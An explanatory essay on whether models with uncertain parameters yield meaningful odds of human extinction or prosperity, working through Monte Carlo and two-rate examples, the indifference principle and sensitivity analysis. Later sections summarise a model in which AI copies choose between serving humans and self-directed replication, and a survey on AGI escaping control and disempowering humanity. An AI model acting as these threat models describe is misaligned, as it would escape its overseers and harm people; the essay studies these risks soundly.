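# Can models with highly uncertain parameters give meaningful odds of human extinction or prosperity?

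## What these models calculate and what "meaningful odds" could mean

A probability-density scenario model is a mathematical model of civilisation's future in which the uncertain inputs are probability distributions instead of single numbers. The modeller calculates the outcomes that follow from those inputs and reports the probabilities of extinction, collapse and lasting prosperity. The name is descriptive rather than standard, and researchers usually call such models Monte Carlo simulations, Markov models or risk analyses. They build them in fields as different as astrobiology, reactor safety and the study of risks from artificial intelligence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. The methods behind the claims ranged from philosophical argument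 to simple models to plain opinion.

These models produce probabilities, such as 25% for extinction and 75% for prosperity. Whether such figures are meaningful depends on what went into them and what the reader wants to use them for.

### The parts of a model

A state variable is a quantity that the model follows through time, such as population, resources or AI capability. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes the long-run future as one or more attributes of civilisation plotted against time. It leaves the vertical axis of its illustrative graph unlabelled because people with different ethical views would want to measure different things, but a modeller who wants to calculate a number has to choose what to measure.

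A parameter is a number, such as a yearly rate of catastrophe, that determines how the state variables change. The parameter that governs population growth usually stays constant throughout a run of the model, even though the population may rise and fall.

A probability density is a curve over a continuous quantity. The area under the curve across a range of values, not the curve's height, is the probability that the quantity falls in that range. When a modeller does not know the value of a parameter, she assigns probabilities to its possible values before running the model. These probabilities make up the parameter distribution. Finally, she defines outcome regions, which are the sets of end states she will count as extinction, as prosperity, or as neither.

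### The calculation, step by step

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) work through a fairly complete example in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They began with ten written scenarios for civilisation a thousand years from now and turned each into a small simulation with two state variables, technological capacity and a stock of resources. Each year, technology grows and the stock shrinks, both by constant amounts. Collapse occurs when the stock runs out or when a random draw falls below the scenario's yearly hazard rate. A collapse cuts technology to a fraction of its former level and is followed by some decades of dormancy. Then part of the original stock returns and growth starts again.

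In their scenario of a centralised authoritarian society under resource stress, the stock starts at 400 units and loses 1.2 a year, so it lasts about 333 years if no shock comes first. The hazard rate is 0.3% a year, so the chance of 333 years without a shock is 0.997 to the power 333, or about 37%. After the first collapse, the society lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 15% of its stock, 60 units, which can last another 50 years at most.

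So far every input is a single number. The next step is to replace the uncertain numbers with probability distributions and do the arithmetic on those, as Kaplan (1981) recommended for real-world calculations in general in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*. Blanco and colleagues put normal distributions (bell curves) with a spread of about 5% around the starting stock and the depletion rate, and let the length of the dormancy vary by about ten years either way. They kept the hazard rate fixed so that they could distinguish collapses due to outside shocks from those due to depletion.

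Other modellers spread their inputs much more widely. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) draws its extinction rates for life, intelligence and space-age civilisation evenly from between 0 and 1. For another input, it uses 10 to the power *x*, with *x* drawn evenly from between 1 and 4. This log-uniform distribution gives each factor of ten the same probability, so the input is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

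The computer then draws one value for each parameter, runs the model to the end, records where it finished, and repeats this thousands of times. If 2,500 of 10,000 runs finish in the extinction region, the estimate is 25%, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. More runs shrink that error but don't correct errors caused by badly chosen parameter distributions.

For a simple enough model one can skip the random draws and integrate. Write θ for all the parameters together and p(θ) for their density. Then

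$$P(\text{outcome}) = \int P(\text{outcome} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

These models calculate the probability of the outcome for each possible setting of the parameters, weight it by how probable that setting is, and add up the results. The total is a model-implied probability, which is the probability of the outcome if the model and its parameter distributions are right. A forecaster's all-things-considered probability also allows for the chance that the model is wrong, so it can be very different.

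Not every model of this kind can be used to estimate the odds of extinction. In Blanco and colleagues' equations, civilisation always recovers after a dormant period, even from an "existential" shock. They instead report a duty cycle, the fraction of a civilisation's lifespan during which it is technologically active, which ranges from about 0.38 to 1.00 across the ten scenarios.

### A two-rate model

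The simplest model that gives odds for both extinction and prosperity has two parameters. Civilisation starts unsettled. Each year it goes extinct with probability *h*, reaches secure prosperity with probability *g*, or stays unsettled. Extinction and secure prosperity are both permanent.

The chance of extinction in the first year is *h*. The chance of extinction in the second year is *h* times the probability of having stayed unsettled through the first, which is 1 − *h* − *g*, and so on for every later year. The sum of that series is

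$$P(\text{extinction}) = \frac{h}{h+g}$$

With *h* at 1% and *g* at 3%, the probability of extinction is 25% and that of secure prosperity is 75%. These are the odds that each outcome eventually happens, with no time limit. After ten years at these rates, there is about an 8% chance that extinction has happened, a 25% chance that prosperity has been secured, and a 66% chance that neither has happened. After a century, the chance that neither has happened is less than 2%, so the other two probabilities are close to their final values.

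Earlier papers have also used constant yearly rates. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the probability that a civilisation survives *y* years as (1 − P) to the power *Ny*, where each of *N* independent actors has the same yearly probability *P* of ending it. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) plots fixed extinction rates of 0.2% and 0.02% a year beside its own forecast, and over a century those come to roughly 18% and 2%. Extinction is the only exit in both set-ups, so a constant rate, however low, makes it certain in the end. The two-rate model stays below 100% because *g* adds a second exit, secure prosperity. That result depends heavily on the assumption that prosperity, once reached, never fails, and it is hard to think of an observation that would tell anyone the value of *g*.

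Now suppose the modeller does not know *h* and thinks 1% and 3% equally likely, with *g* still at 3%. If *h* is 1%, the probability of extinction is 25%; if *h* is 3%, it is 50%. The general formula weights each probability by one half and gives 37.5%.

### A welfare index

Another example uses no yearly rates. Suppose a modeller measures the state of civilisation at some future date with one welfare index, and her probability distribution for it is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. She counts values below −1 as ruin and values above 2 as prosperity.

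The line for ruin is two standard deviations below the mean, and 2.3% of the distribution falls below it. The line for prosperity is one standard deviation above the mean, and 15.9% falls above it. The remaining 82% or so covers futures that are neither. Moving either line would change the percentages even if no belief about the future changed.

The welfare index represents uncertainty as a probability density over the outcome itself, without describing how civilisation gets there. In the two-rate model, the modeller has to specify a mechanism, though a very crude one, and the odds follow from it.

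### Scenarios without numbers, numbers without a model

Much serious writing on the future of civilisation contains no probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and trace the chain of failures that would have to occur before AI could cause any of them. They write an equation for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. But they hold that neither quantity has an agreed scale, treat the equation as shorthand, and decline to estimate a probability of extinction. Baum and colleagues likewise sort futures into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space, and argue about which are possible or unlikely without giving percentages.

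Narratives of this kind can show what would have to go wrong, which a bare percentage cannot. Beard and colleagues think this is not enough. They hold that people who want to reduce existential risk need quantification to weigh threats against one another and set priorities. That is a fair point about what decision makers need, but it does not provide evidence for the numbers. A modeller also has to add a lot to the narratives. Blanco and colleagues worked from ten scenarios that came with growth rates, but they derived the other parameter values from the stories by what they call "structured reasoning", and they state that their values for collapse and recovery do not rest on observation. To get a single probability for civilisation as a whole, someone would also have to decide how likely each of the ten scenarios is.

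At the other extreme, some forecasters simply name a figure. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least in part on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. A bare estimate may well draw on more considerations than any model can include, but a reader who disagrees with it can't see which assumption to dispute. With an explicit model, a reader who thinks 3% a year is too optimistic a value for *g* can enter 1% and see that the probability of extinction becomes 50%. This makes the disagreement easier to find, though it gives no reason to believe that either value of *g* is correct.

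### Chance and ignorance

The 25% and the 37.5% from the two-rate model reflect different kinds of uncertainty. In the 25% case, the modeller knows both rates and is uncertain only about how chance will determine the outcome. In the 37.5% case, she is also uncertain about the rates themselves.

Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates how a probability can express ignorance alone. Someone flips a coin and slaps it against her wrist. The coin has already landed, so the result is no longer a matter of chance, but she can reasonably say that it is heads with probability 50% because she is describing her own state of knowledge.

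*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls these two ideas "frequency" and "probability". Frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and probability is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. An analyst who does not know a frequency can put a probability distribution over its possible values, and the mean of that distribution is then her probability for the next trial. In the two-rate model, *h* corresponds to a frequency, and the modeller's distribution for *h* expresses her uncertainty about it.

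*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same idea to civilisations in general. The unknown frequency is the fraction of civilisations that survive every threat they face. For a single threat the paper takes a flat density, so that any surviving fraction between 0 and 1 is equally probable, and the average is one half. For *N* independent threats, each with its own flat density, the density of the overall fraction *f* works out as

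$$p(f) = \frac{|\ln f|^{N-1}}{(N-1)!}$$

and the average falls to one half to the power *N*, which for five threats is about 3%. Nobody has observed a civilisation's demise to arrive at that 3%; it follows from an assumption about how to represent ignorance.

A 50% probability of extinction might come from a random process that kills half of all civilisations like ours, or from an even split between a theory on which we are certainly doomed and one on which we are certainly safe. The difference matters in practice because research could move the split between theories close to 0% or 100%, while studying a fully random process would not change its odds.

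Humanity may also have no frequency of extinction to be uncertain about, since there is only one human civilisation and its history will not be repeated. Kaplan and Garrick answer with a thought experiment in which we imagine taking the same course of action many times and count how often it ends badly. This is easy to picture for a turbine that trips now and then. For a civilisation, the count depends on what stays the same between imagined runs, such as the technology, the governments or the individual people in charge, and modellers seldom specify this.

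### Three senses of "meaningful"

The percentages could be meaningful because they match long-run frequencies, because they express a coherent degree of belief, or because they improve a decision. People who argue about extinction odds often have different senses in mind. Murphy (1993) drew a similar distinction for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?*, separating how well a forecast matches what happened from how consistent it is with the forecaster's own judgement and how valuable it is to the people who use it.

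We need a record of outcomes to show that probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster gives many days a 25% chance of rain, it should rain on about a quarter of them, and rainfall records can show whether it did. Human extinction has only one trial, and no one would be left to record it if it happened. A modeller can still check records of smaller events, such as near misses or failures of particular safeguards, but a good match there supports a component of the model, not its final probability of extinction.

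A degree of belief depends less on the world and more on the forecaster, because it measures how confident the forecaster is. Kaplan and Garrick explain this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident in it as in drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or less. In Arbital's terms, a person who puts 50% on heads would bet on it at even odds. Her beliefs are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For instance, her probabilities for extinction, prosperity and all other outcomes must add up to 100%.

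Any correctly programmed model passes that test, so passing it proves little. It is harder to establish whether the modeller believes her own inputs. The evidence would be her written reasons for each distribution, or the bets and other choices she bases on them, and outsiders rarely have it. For example, Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared weather forecasts with observations in some detail, but wrote that they could say nothing about consistency, meaning whether the forecasts matched the forecasters' beliefs. Blanco and colleagues chose their values for collapse and recovery to explore contrasting futures, so their results should not be read as betting odds.

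Kaplan and Garrick required more of probabilities than coherence. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they held that two rational people with the same total evidence must assign the same probabilities. If this held in practice, a model-implied probability could be considered objective in a sense. That seems doubtful for extinction. Beard and colleagues point out that when evidence is sparse, starting assumptions matter far more than in ordinary science, and two careful modellers can start from different assumptions without either making an identifiable mistake.

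Odds could also be meaningful because they help people make decisions, which for Kaplan and Garrick is the whole purpose of quantifying risk. A forecast's usefulness can differ from its accuracy. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers under the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but helps almost nobody. It also describes a forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots, which scores badly on most measures but may still be very valuable to whoever writes the public bulletin.

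To show that a model is useful, one would list the options, the choice someone would make without the model and the choice they would make with it, and give some reason to think the change is an improvement. The two-rate model can provide part of this evidence even if its 25% is far off. At the original rates, halving *h* lowers the probability of extinction from 25% to about 14%, while raising *g* by a third lowers it to 20%. Halving *h* lowers the probability more at any positive values of the two rates, so a decision maker who accepts the form of the model and faces equal costs can rank the two policies without knowing either rate. If the costs differ, whether halving *h* is worth the money depends on the value of *h*, which nobody has measured. If *h* were 0.01% a year instead of 1%, halving it would remove less than 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk.

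## How much the odds move when the parameter assumptions change

Nobody has measured either rate in the two-rate model, so a modeller has to choose a distribution for each. Suppose she thinks the extinction rate *h* and the prosperity rate *g* both lie between 0.01% and 10% a year, and she gives each a log-uniform distribution over that range. The model-implied probability of extinction is then exactly 50%, because swapping the two rates would change nothing. Any other distribution would also give 50% if she used it for both rates, so the figure comes from the symmetry of her assumptions and is not evidence about civilisation.

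### Six distributions for one rate

To find the odds when the two distributions differ, we can first hold *h* fixed and average over *g*. A log-uniform distribution for *g* between *a* and *b* has density 1/(*g* ln(*b*/*a*)). Because *h*/(*g*(*h* + *g*)) equals 1/*g* − 1/(*h* + *g*), the average is

$$P(\text{extinction}\mid h)=\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b \frac{h}{h+g}\,\frac{dg}{g}=1+\frac{\ln\frac{h+a}{h+b}}{\ln(b/a)}$$

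With *a* at 0.0001 and *b* at 0.1, this gives a 10% probability of extinction if *h* is 0.01% a year, 35% if it is 0.1%, 65% if it is 1% and 90% if it is 10%. The second step is to average these values over the distribution of *h*. Throughout the table, *g* keeps its original log-uniform distribution.

| Distribution of *h* | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.01% to 10% a year | 50% |
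| Log-uniform, 0.001% to 1% a year | 25% |
| Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 0.1% a year | 9% |
| Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 10% a year | 31% |
| Uniform, 0.01% to 10% a year | 80% |
| Uniform in the average waiting time 1/*h*, 10 to 10,000 years | 20% |

Moving the whole range of *h* down by a factor of ten halves the probability of extinction, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the modeller now thinks extinction is slower. The fourth row is more awkward, because lowering only the bottom of the range, to allow for the chance that *h* is tiny, still cuts the probability from 50% to 31%. The two extra factors of ten at the bottom account for two fifths of the total probability. The modeller can't avoid choosing a lower limit by extending the range to zero, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between zero and any positive rate.

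The last two rows keep the original endpoints and change only the shape of the distribution. A uniform distribution over the rate puts 90% of the probability on values above 1% a year, where the log-uniform one puts a third. If the modeller instead treats every average wait between 10 and 10,000 years as equally probable, less than 1% of the probability is on rates above 1%. The shape also affects how much the endpoints matter. With a distribution uniform in the rate, lowering the bottom of the range to 0.0001% would change the answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though the same endpoint can matter a great deal under another shape.

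### Why no distribution is neutral

A modeller who knows nothing about *h* might still want a distribution that adds no assumptions of her own. The traditional method is the principle of indifference, under which we give alternatives equal probabilities when we know no reason to favour one of them. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors. It is problematic for continuous quantities, because a distribution that is uniform over a rate is not uniform over the rate's logarithm.

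*Interpretations of Probability*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. Treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. The 80%, 50% and 20% in the table arise in the same way, from treating all values of the rate, its logarithm and the waiting time, respectively, as equally likely. A rate of 1% a year is equivalent to an average wait of 100 years, but the modeller's odds depend on which of these quantities she assumes is evenly distributed.

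The puzzle goes back to Joseph Bertrand, who asked in the late 1880s how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) contains a proof that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference.

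*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that Bertrand's problem has a unique answer once we state it unambiguously and apply indifference where the randomness enters. This seems reasonable for cubes, since we could visit the factory to find out whether the machine sets lengths or volumes. It helps much less with *h*, because if some process assigned our civilisation its extinction rate, nobody can inspect that process.

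E. T. Jaynes, whose view of probability Kaplan and Garrick followed, proposed instead that two problems in which we have the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. If we know nothing about the size of a rate, we know nothing about it whether we measure it per year or per century, and the log-uniform distribution is the one that stays the same when the units change. This is a fair reason to prefer log-uniform distributions for rates when there is no evidence, but it doesn't determine the endpoints. The distribution gives no probabilities without endpoints, because the total area under the curve is infinite, and moving one endpoint was enough to change 50% to 31%.

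### When evidence narrows the range

If modellers have evidence that confines *h* to a narrow range, the shape of its distribution matters little. For example, with *g* at 3% a year and *h* between 1% and 3%, the probability of extinction is 37% under a log-uniform distribution and 39% under a uniform one.

How far a historical record narrows the range depends largely on whether it contains the event in question. Suppose a kind of disaster has happened five times in 500 years, at a constant rate. A modeller who started with the uniform distribution between 0.01% and 10% would now estimate the yearly rate at about 1.2%, and one who started with the log-uniform distribution would estimate about 1.0%. Now suppose the record covers 100 years and contains no disasters, as any human record must when the disaster is human extinction. Their estimates would be about 1.0% and 0.25%, a fourfold difference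 due entirely to their starting distributions.

The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we have enough data on asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions to estimate how often very dangerous ones occur. The chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years is around 1 in 14,000. Someone who answered 5% out of modesty would be about 700 times too high. But the asteroid data only let us estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, not whether people would manage to deflect one.

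Terrorism is a harder case, even though researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which titotal extends to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years, an estimate titotal recommends not taking very seriously. The power law holds over about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the calculation assumes that it continues for another seven. A slight downward curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Data constrain a parameter well when they include events of about the right size and the conditions that produced those events still hold. Neither is true of extinction caused by AI, because the corresponding data barely exist and would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

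Modellers who lack data can ask experts for a distribution. This can work when the experts have seen many similar cases and learned how their estimates turned out, as weather forecasters have. Answers about extinction, however, can depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 5% when answering in percentages. In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Experts might not shift as far as these members of the public, but the result suggests that modellers should ask in more than one format before treating anyone's answer as a constraint.

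### Thresholds

A model fitted to a lot of data can still leave the odds uncertain if its outcome depends on a threshold. *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (Dolgonosov, 2020) tracks world population, the stock of knowledge in use, fossil fuels' share of energy consumption, carbon dioxide and temperature. In the model, knowledge lets people replace fossil fuels, warming holds back population growth, and a smaller population produces and preserves less knowledge. Dolgonosov fitted the equations to historical data, including the number of books in the Library of Congress as a measure of knowledge.

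The fitting left two parameters free, the rate at which civilisation loses knowledge and the population's sensitivity to warming. The second is different from climate sensitivity, which is the amount of warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide causes. Dolgonosov ran about 90 scenarios, and in every one the population either settled at a steady level or died out.

A change of 0.01 in temperature sensitivity can make the difference between recovery and collapse. With a low rate of knowledge loss and a sensitivity of 3.39, population peaks at 9 billion in 2050, falls to 4.8 billion by 2512 and then recovers to more than 10 billion. With a sensitivity of 3.40, it follows almost the same path until 2300 but never recovers, and by 2940 it has dropped below 0.1 billion, which Dolgonosov counts as the end of civilisation. At a higher rate of knowledge loss, the threshold is between 2.96 and 2.97,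 and the best fit to the historical data lies right on it.

Dolgonosov reports that sensitivities from 2.7 to 3.3, with suitable rates of knowledge loss, fit the data about as well as the best one. That range includes both survival and extinction. He concludes that civilisation is "at the edge of stability", but a more cautious reading is that we cannot tell from the data which side of the edge we are on. Another lifetime of population figures would not settle it either, because the scenarios at 2.96 and 2.97 both have 8.9 billion people in 2100.

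He did not put probabilities on the parameters, but someone could. Each parameter setting in a model like this leads to certain survival or certain extinction, so the probability of extinction is the share of the parameter distribution on the extinction side of the line. At the best-fitting rate of knowledge loss, a uniform distribution for sensitivity between 2.7 and 3.3 gives about a 56% probability of extinction. Lowering the top of the range to 3.1 reduces that to about 34%. If the whole range lay below 2.96, the probability would be 0%, and small changes that kept the range below 2.96 would have no effect. A threshold can therefore make the odds extremely sensitive to an assumption or completely insensitive to it, depending on where the range falls.

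Dolgonosov puts more weight on the qualitative picture than on the numbers, whose accuracy he calls unclear. Some of the projected extinctions are also very remote. At a sensitivity of 2.97, civilisation ends in the year 20292, and the rate of knowledge loss seems unlikely to stay constant until then.

### An AI model run over wide ranges

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested how often a threshold condition holds when several parameters vary together. In their model, copies of an AI system compete for resources and multiply. A copy can either behave in an "aligned" way, by spending a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, or put everything into its own replication. Copies in a family share software and infrastructure, so a shock hits all of them at once, with probability *p* in each AI generation. Humans then help restore the copies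 and try to favour the aligned ones.

Aligned behaviour works as insurance for the AI family. It slows growth in normal times but makes rescue more likely after a shock. If humans restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, and the AI has no other means of recovery, natural selection favours an aligned share of

$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1}$$

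with negative values set to zero and values above one set to one. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the amount lost because some help reaches copies that did nothing to earn it.

Lo and Zhao tested whether this share exceeds the share needed to keep the human population growing as AI becomes ever more abundant. The required share depends on how much good an aligned copy does and how much harm a self-directed one does. If the good and the harm are equal, the required share is one half.

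They had no measurements for these quantities, so they chose illustrative ranges. The shock probability ranged from 0.1% to 5% and the cost of alignment from 2% to 50%, both log-uniform. Three other parameters had uniform distributions: the required share (10% to 90%), how reliably institutions help the copies they classify as aligned (50% to 100%), and how often institutions misclassify a copy (0% to 30%). The last two determine *s*. They drew 400,000 combinations for each scenario.

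The condition held in only 2.4% of the baseline draws because *p*/*c* is usually too low. At the middle of the two log-uniform ranges, *p* is about 0.7% and *c* is 10%, so *p*/*c* is about 7%. That is below the lowest required share in the range, even before subtracting anything for badly targeted help.

Lo and Zhao then replaced four of the baseline assumptions with more favourable ones. With all four changes, the condition held in 99.7% of draws. The table shows the results of making each change alone and of making only the other three.

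| Assumption changed | More favourable range | Condition holds with this change alone | Condition holds with the other three changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock probability | 1% to 10% | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| Targeting of human help | Reliability 90% to 100%, misclassification 0% to 5% | 10.4% | 62.9% |
| Cost of alignment | 0.5% to 5% | 20.1% | 66.4% |
| Required aligned share | 2% to 20% | 5.5% | 88.9% |

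Changing the shapes of the distributions had a smaller effect. The condition held in 1.5% of draws with uniform distributions for *p* and *c*, in 3.2% with a log-uniform distribution for the required share, and in 3.2% with log-uniform distributions for the two targeting parameters. The change is much smaller than the two-rate model's jump from 50% to 80%, probably because the condition fails almost everywhere within the baseline ranges. A new shape only redistributes probability within those ranges, so it can't bring in different cases as a new range does.

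When the model also let humans reward favoured copies in normal times, not only after a shock, a reward worth 5% of a copy's normal output raised the baseline figure from 2.4% to 10.7%, and one worth 20% raised it to 36.4%. Giving AI systems a capacity to restore themselves equal to a tenth of the human capacity had the opposite effect, eliminating aligned behaviour in 95% of the baseline draws. Both changes alter the model's causal structure rather than its parameter ranges, so they fall under structural uncertainty.

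Lo and Zhao warn against reading 2.4% as humanity's chance of surviving AI. Their fractions describe sampled parameter combinations and, without distributions grounded in evidence, "should not be interpreted as probabilities of future outcomes". They also point out that meeting the condition would not by itself establish that humans and AI coexist. Failing it does not establish extinction either. In a related version of the model, where AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit, they prove that an AI population that depends entirely on human restoration cannot drive the human population to zero.

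### Changing one input or all of them

So far we have asked how much the odds move. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calls this uncertainty analysis when it covers the output as a whole, and reserves "sensitivity analysis" for finding which inputs are responsible for the uncertainty. A modeller needs to know which inputs those are to decide what to research.

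The usual method is to change one input at a time while holding the others at their central values. It takes little computation and is easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the input that changed. But as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out, such methods cannot detect joint effects between inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes global sensitivity analysis as covering the entire space of possible inputs, so the other inputs vary too.

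Lo and Zhao's results show how much the simpler method can miss. Each of their scenarios samples all the parameters, but suppose we had seen only the four scenarios with a single change. These raise the baseline of 2.4% by 9.5, 8.0, 17.7 and 3.1 percentage points. If we added these gains to the baseline, we would expect about 41% with all four changes, but the actual figure is 99.7%.

We would also have misjudged which assumption matters most. Better targeting adds only 8 points when it is changed first, less than either cheaper alignment or more frequent shocks, but 37 points when it is changed last, more than any of the others. The order matters because accurate targeting achieves little if the insurance is hardly worth having, and even valuable insurance achieves little if humans rescue everyone regardless.

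Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis misses. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and all the points it reaches lie within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes unexplored. This doesn't matter if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect throughout the space. But of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed from many fields, 61% used clearly nonlinear models, and about a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis.

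The two-rate model is nonlinear as well. If *g* is 10% a year, raising *h* from 0.01% to 10% takes the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 50%. If *g* is 0.01%, the same change takes it from 50% to 99.9%. A common global measure accounts for this by estimating the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of one input. With both rates log-uniform between 0.01% and 10%, that share is about 46% for each, and the remaining 8% of the variance comes from their interaction.

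Modellers may also have a less respectable reason for avoiding global methods. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that varying every input across an honest range can produce results too wide-ranging to be useful to whoever commissioned the work, which tempts modellers to narrow the inputs until the output looks acceptable. Readers of extinction odds should therefore check how the modeller justified the input ranges as well as how thoroughly she explored them.

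A global analysis also depends on the input distributions. If we make *h* uniform over the same range and leave *g* log-uniform, the share of the variance due to *h* falls from 46% to about 22%, and the share due to *g* rises to about 70%. So two modellers who disagree only about the shape of one distribution could disagree about which rate to study first.

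## How a spread of possible risks becomes one probability

When both yearly rates in the two-rate model are log-uniform between 0.01% and 10%, the overall probability of extinction is 50%, but only about 11% of individual draws give a risk between 40% and 60%. The risk in a draw, *h*/(*h* + *g*), depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It is below 10% when *g* is more than nine times *h*, which happens in about 23% of draws, and above 90% in another 23%. The modeller's 50% mostly reflects her uncertainty about whether civilisation is fairly safe or probably doomed.

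### Linking the two rates

These shares assume that the two rates are independent, but they might well be connected. Faster technological progress could raise both by producing dangerous weapons and the means of securing prosperity sooner. Competent government could lower *h* and raise *g*. The table compares independent rates with the two most extreme links between them, keeping the same log-uniform distribution for each rate.

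| Link between the rates | Draws with risk under 10% | Draws with risk over 90% | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* always equals *h* | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| *g* is high exactly when *h* is low | 34% | 34% | 50% |

The average stays at 50% because the two rates have the same distribution and each link is symmetric between them. If the distributions differ, a link can change the average too. For example, if the range for *h* is ten times lower, at 0.001% to 1% a year, the average is 25% when the rates are independent, 9% when they rise and fall together, and 33% when they move in opposite directions.

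To bet on whether one civilisation goes extinct, you need only the average probability. The spread matters when several outcomes depend on the same unknown rates. Suppose two isolated settlements have the same *h* and *g*, but chance events in one don't affect the other. The probability that both go extinct is 25% if *g* always equals *h*, 38% if the rates are independent and 43% if they move in opposite directions. The spread also affects the value of research. Measuring the rates would not change the probability of extinction if *g* always equals *h*, but if they move in opposite directions, it would move that probability below 10% or above 90% about two-thirds of the time.

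### The missing aliens

The Fermi paradox is a well-known puzzle in which people averaged the wrong quantity. The universe has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. People usually estimate how many civilisations there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of planets per star and the share of planets where life begins.

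In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) objected that people enter one best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, even though some factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. They replaced the guesses with distributions and found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

A simplified version with one uncertain number shows how this can happen. Suppose the expected number of other civilisations has a log-uniform distribution between one in a million and one million. Its average is about 36,000, which makes the empty sky look very surprising. But half of the distribution is below one, and if the actual number follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected number, the probability that there are no other civilisations is 48%.

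The argument shows that the average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance of none. This doesn't prove that we are alone, and in a summary of the paper Sandberg claims only that the probability is not negligible. He adds that even a little more information can change our beliefs a lot, as we should expect when the distribution is so wide.

Each possible value for the expected number of other civilisations gives a probability that there are none, and the 48% is itself the arithmetic mean of those probabilities. People who found it paradoxical that we see no other civilisations had averaged the number of civilisations, when they needed to average the probability that there are none.

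### Applying the method to AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied the same approach to the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if built, escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put this risk at about 15% and said a figure of 3% would substantially change its plans.

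Bates adapted a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. All six must happen for the catastrophe to occur. In a survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% |
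| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% average when Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk. For the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the product was higher, at 29.6%. Most of the gap came from the fifth step, where their average was 75.9%.

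Bates then had a computer choose one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can compensate. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that.

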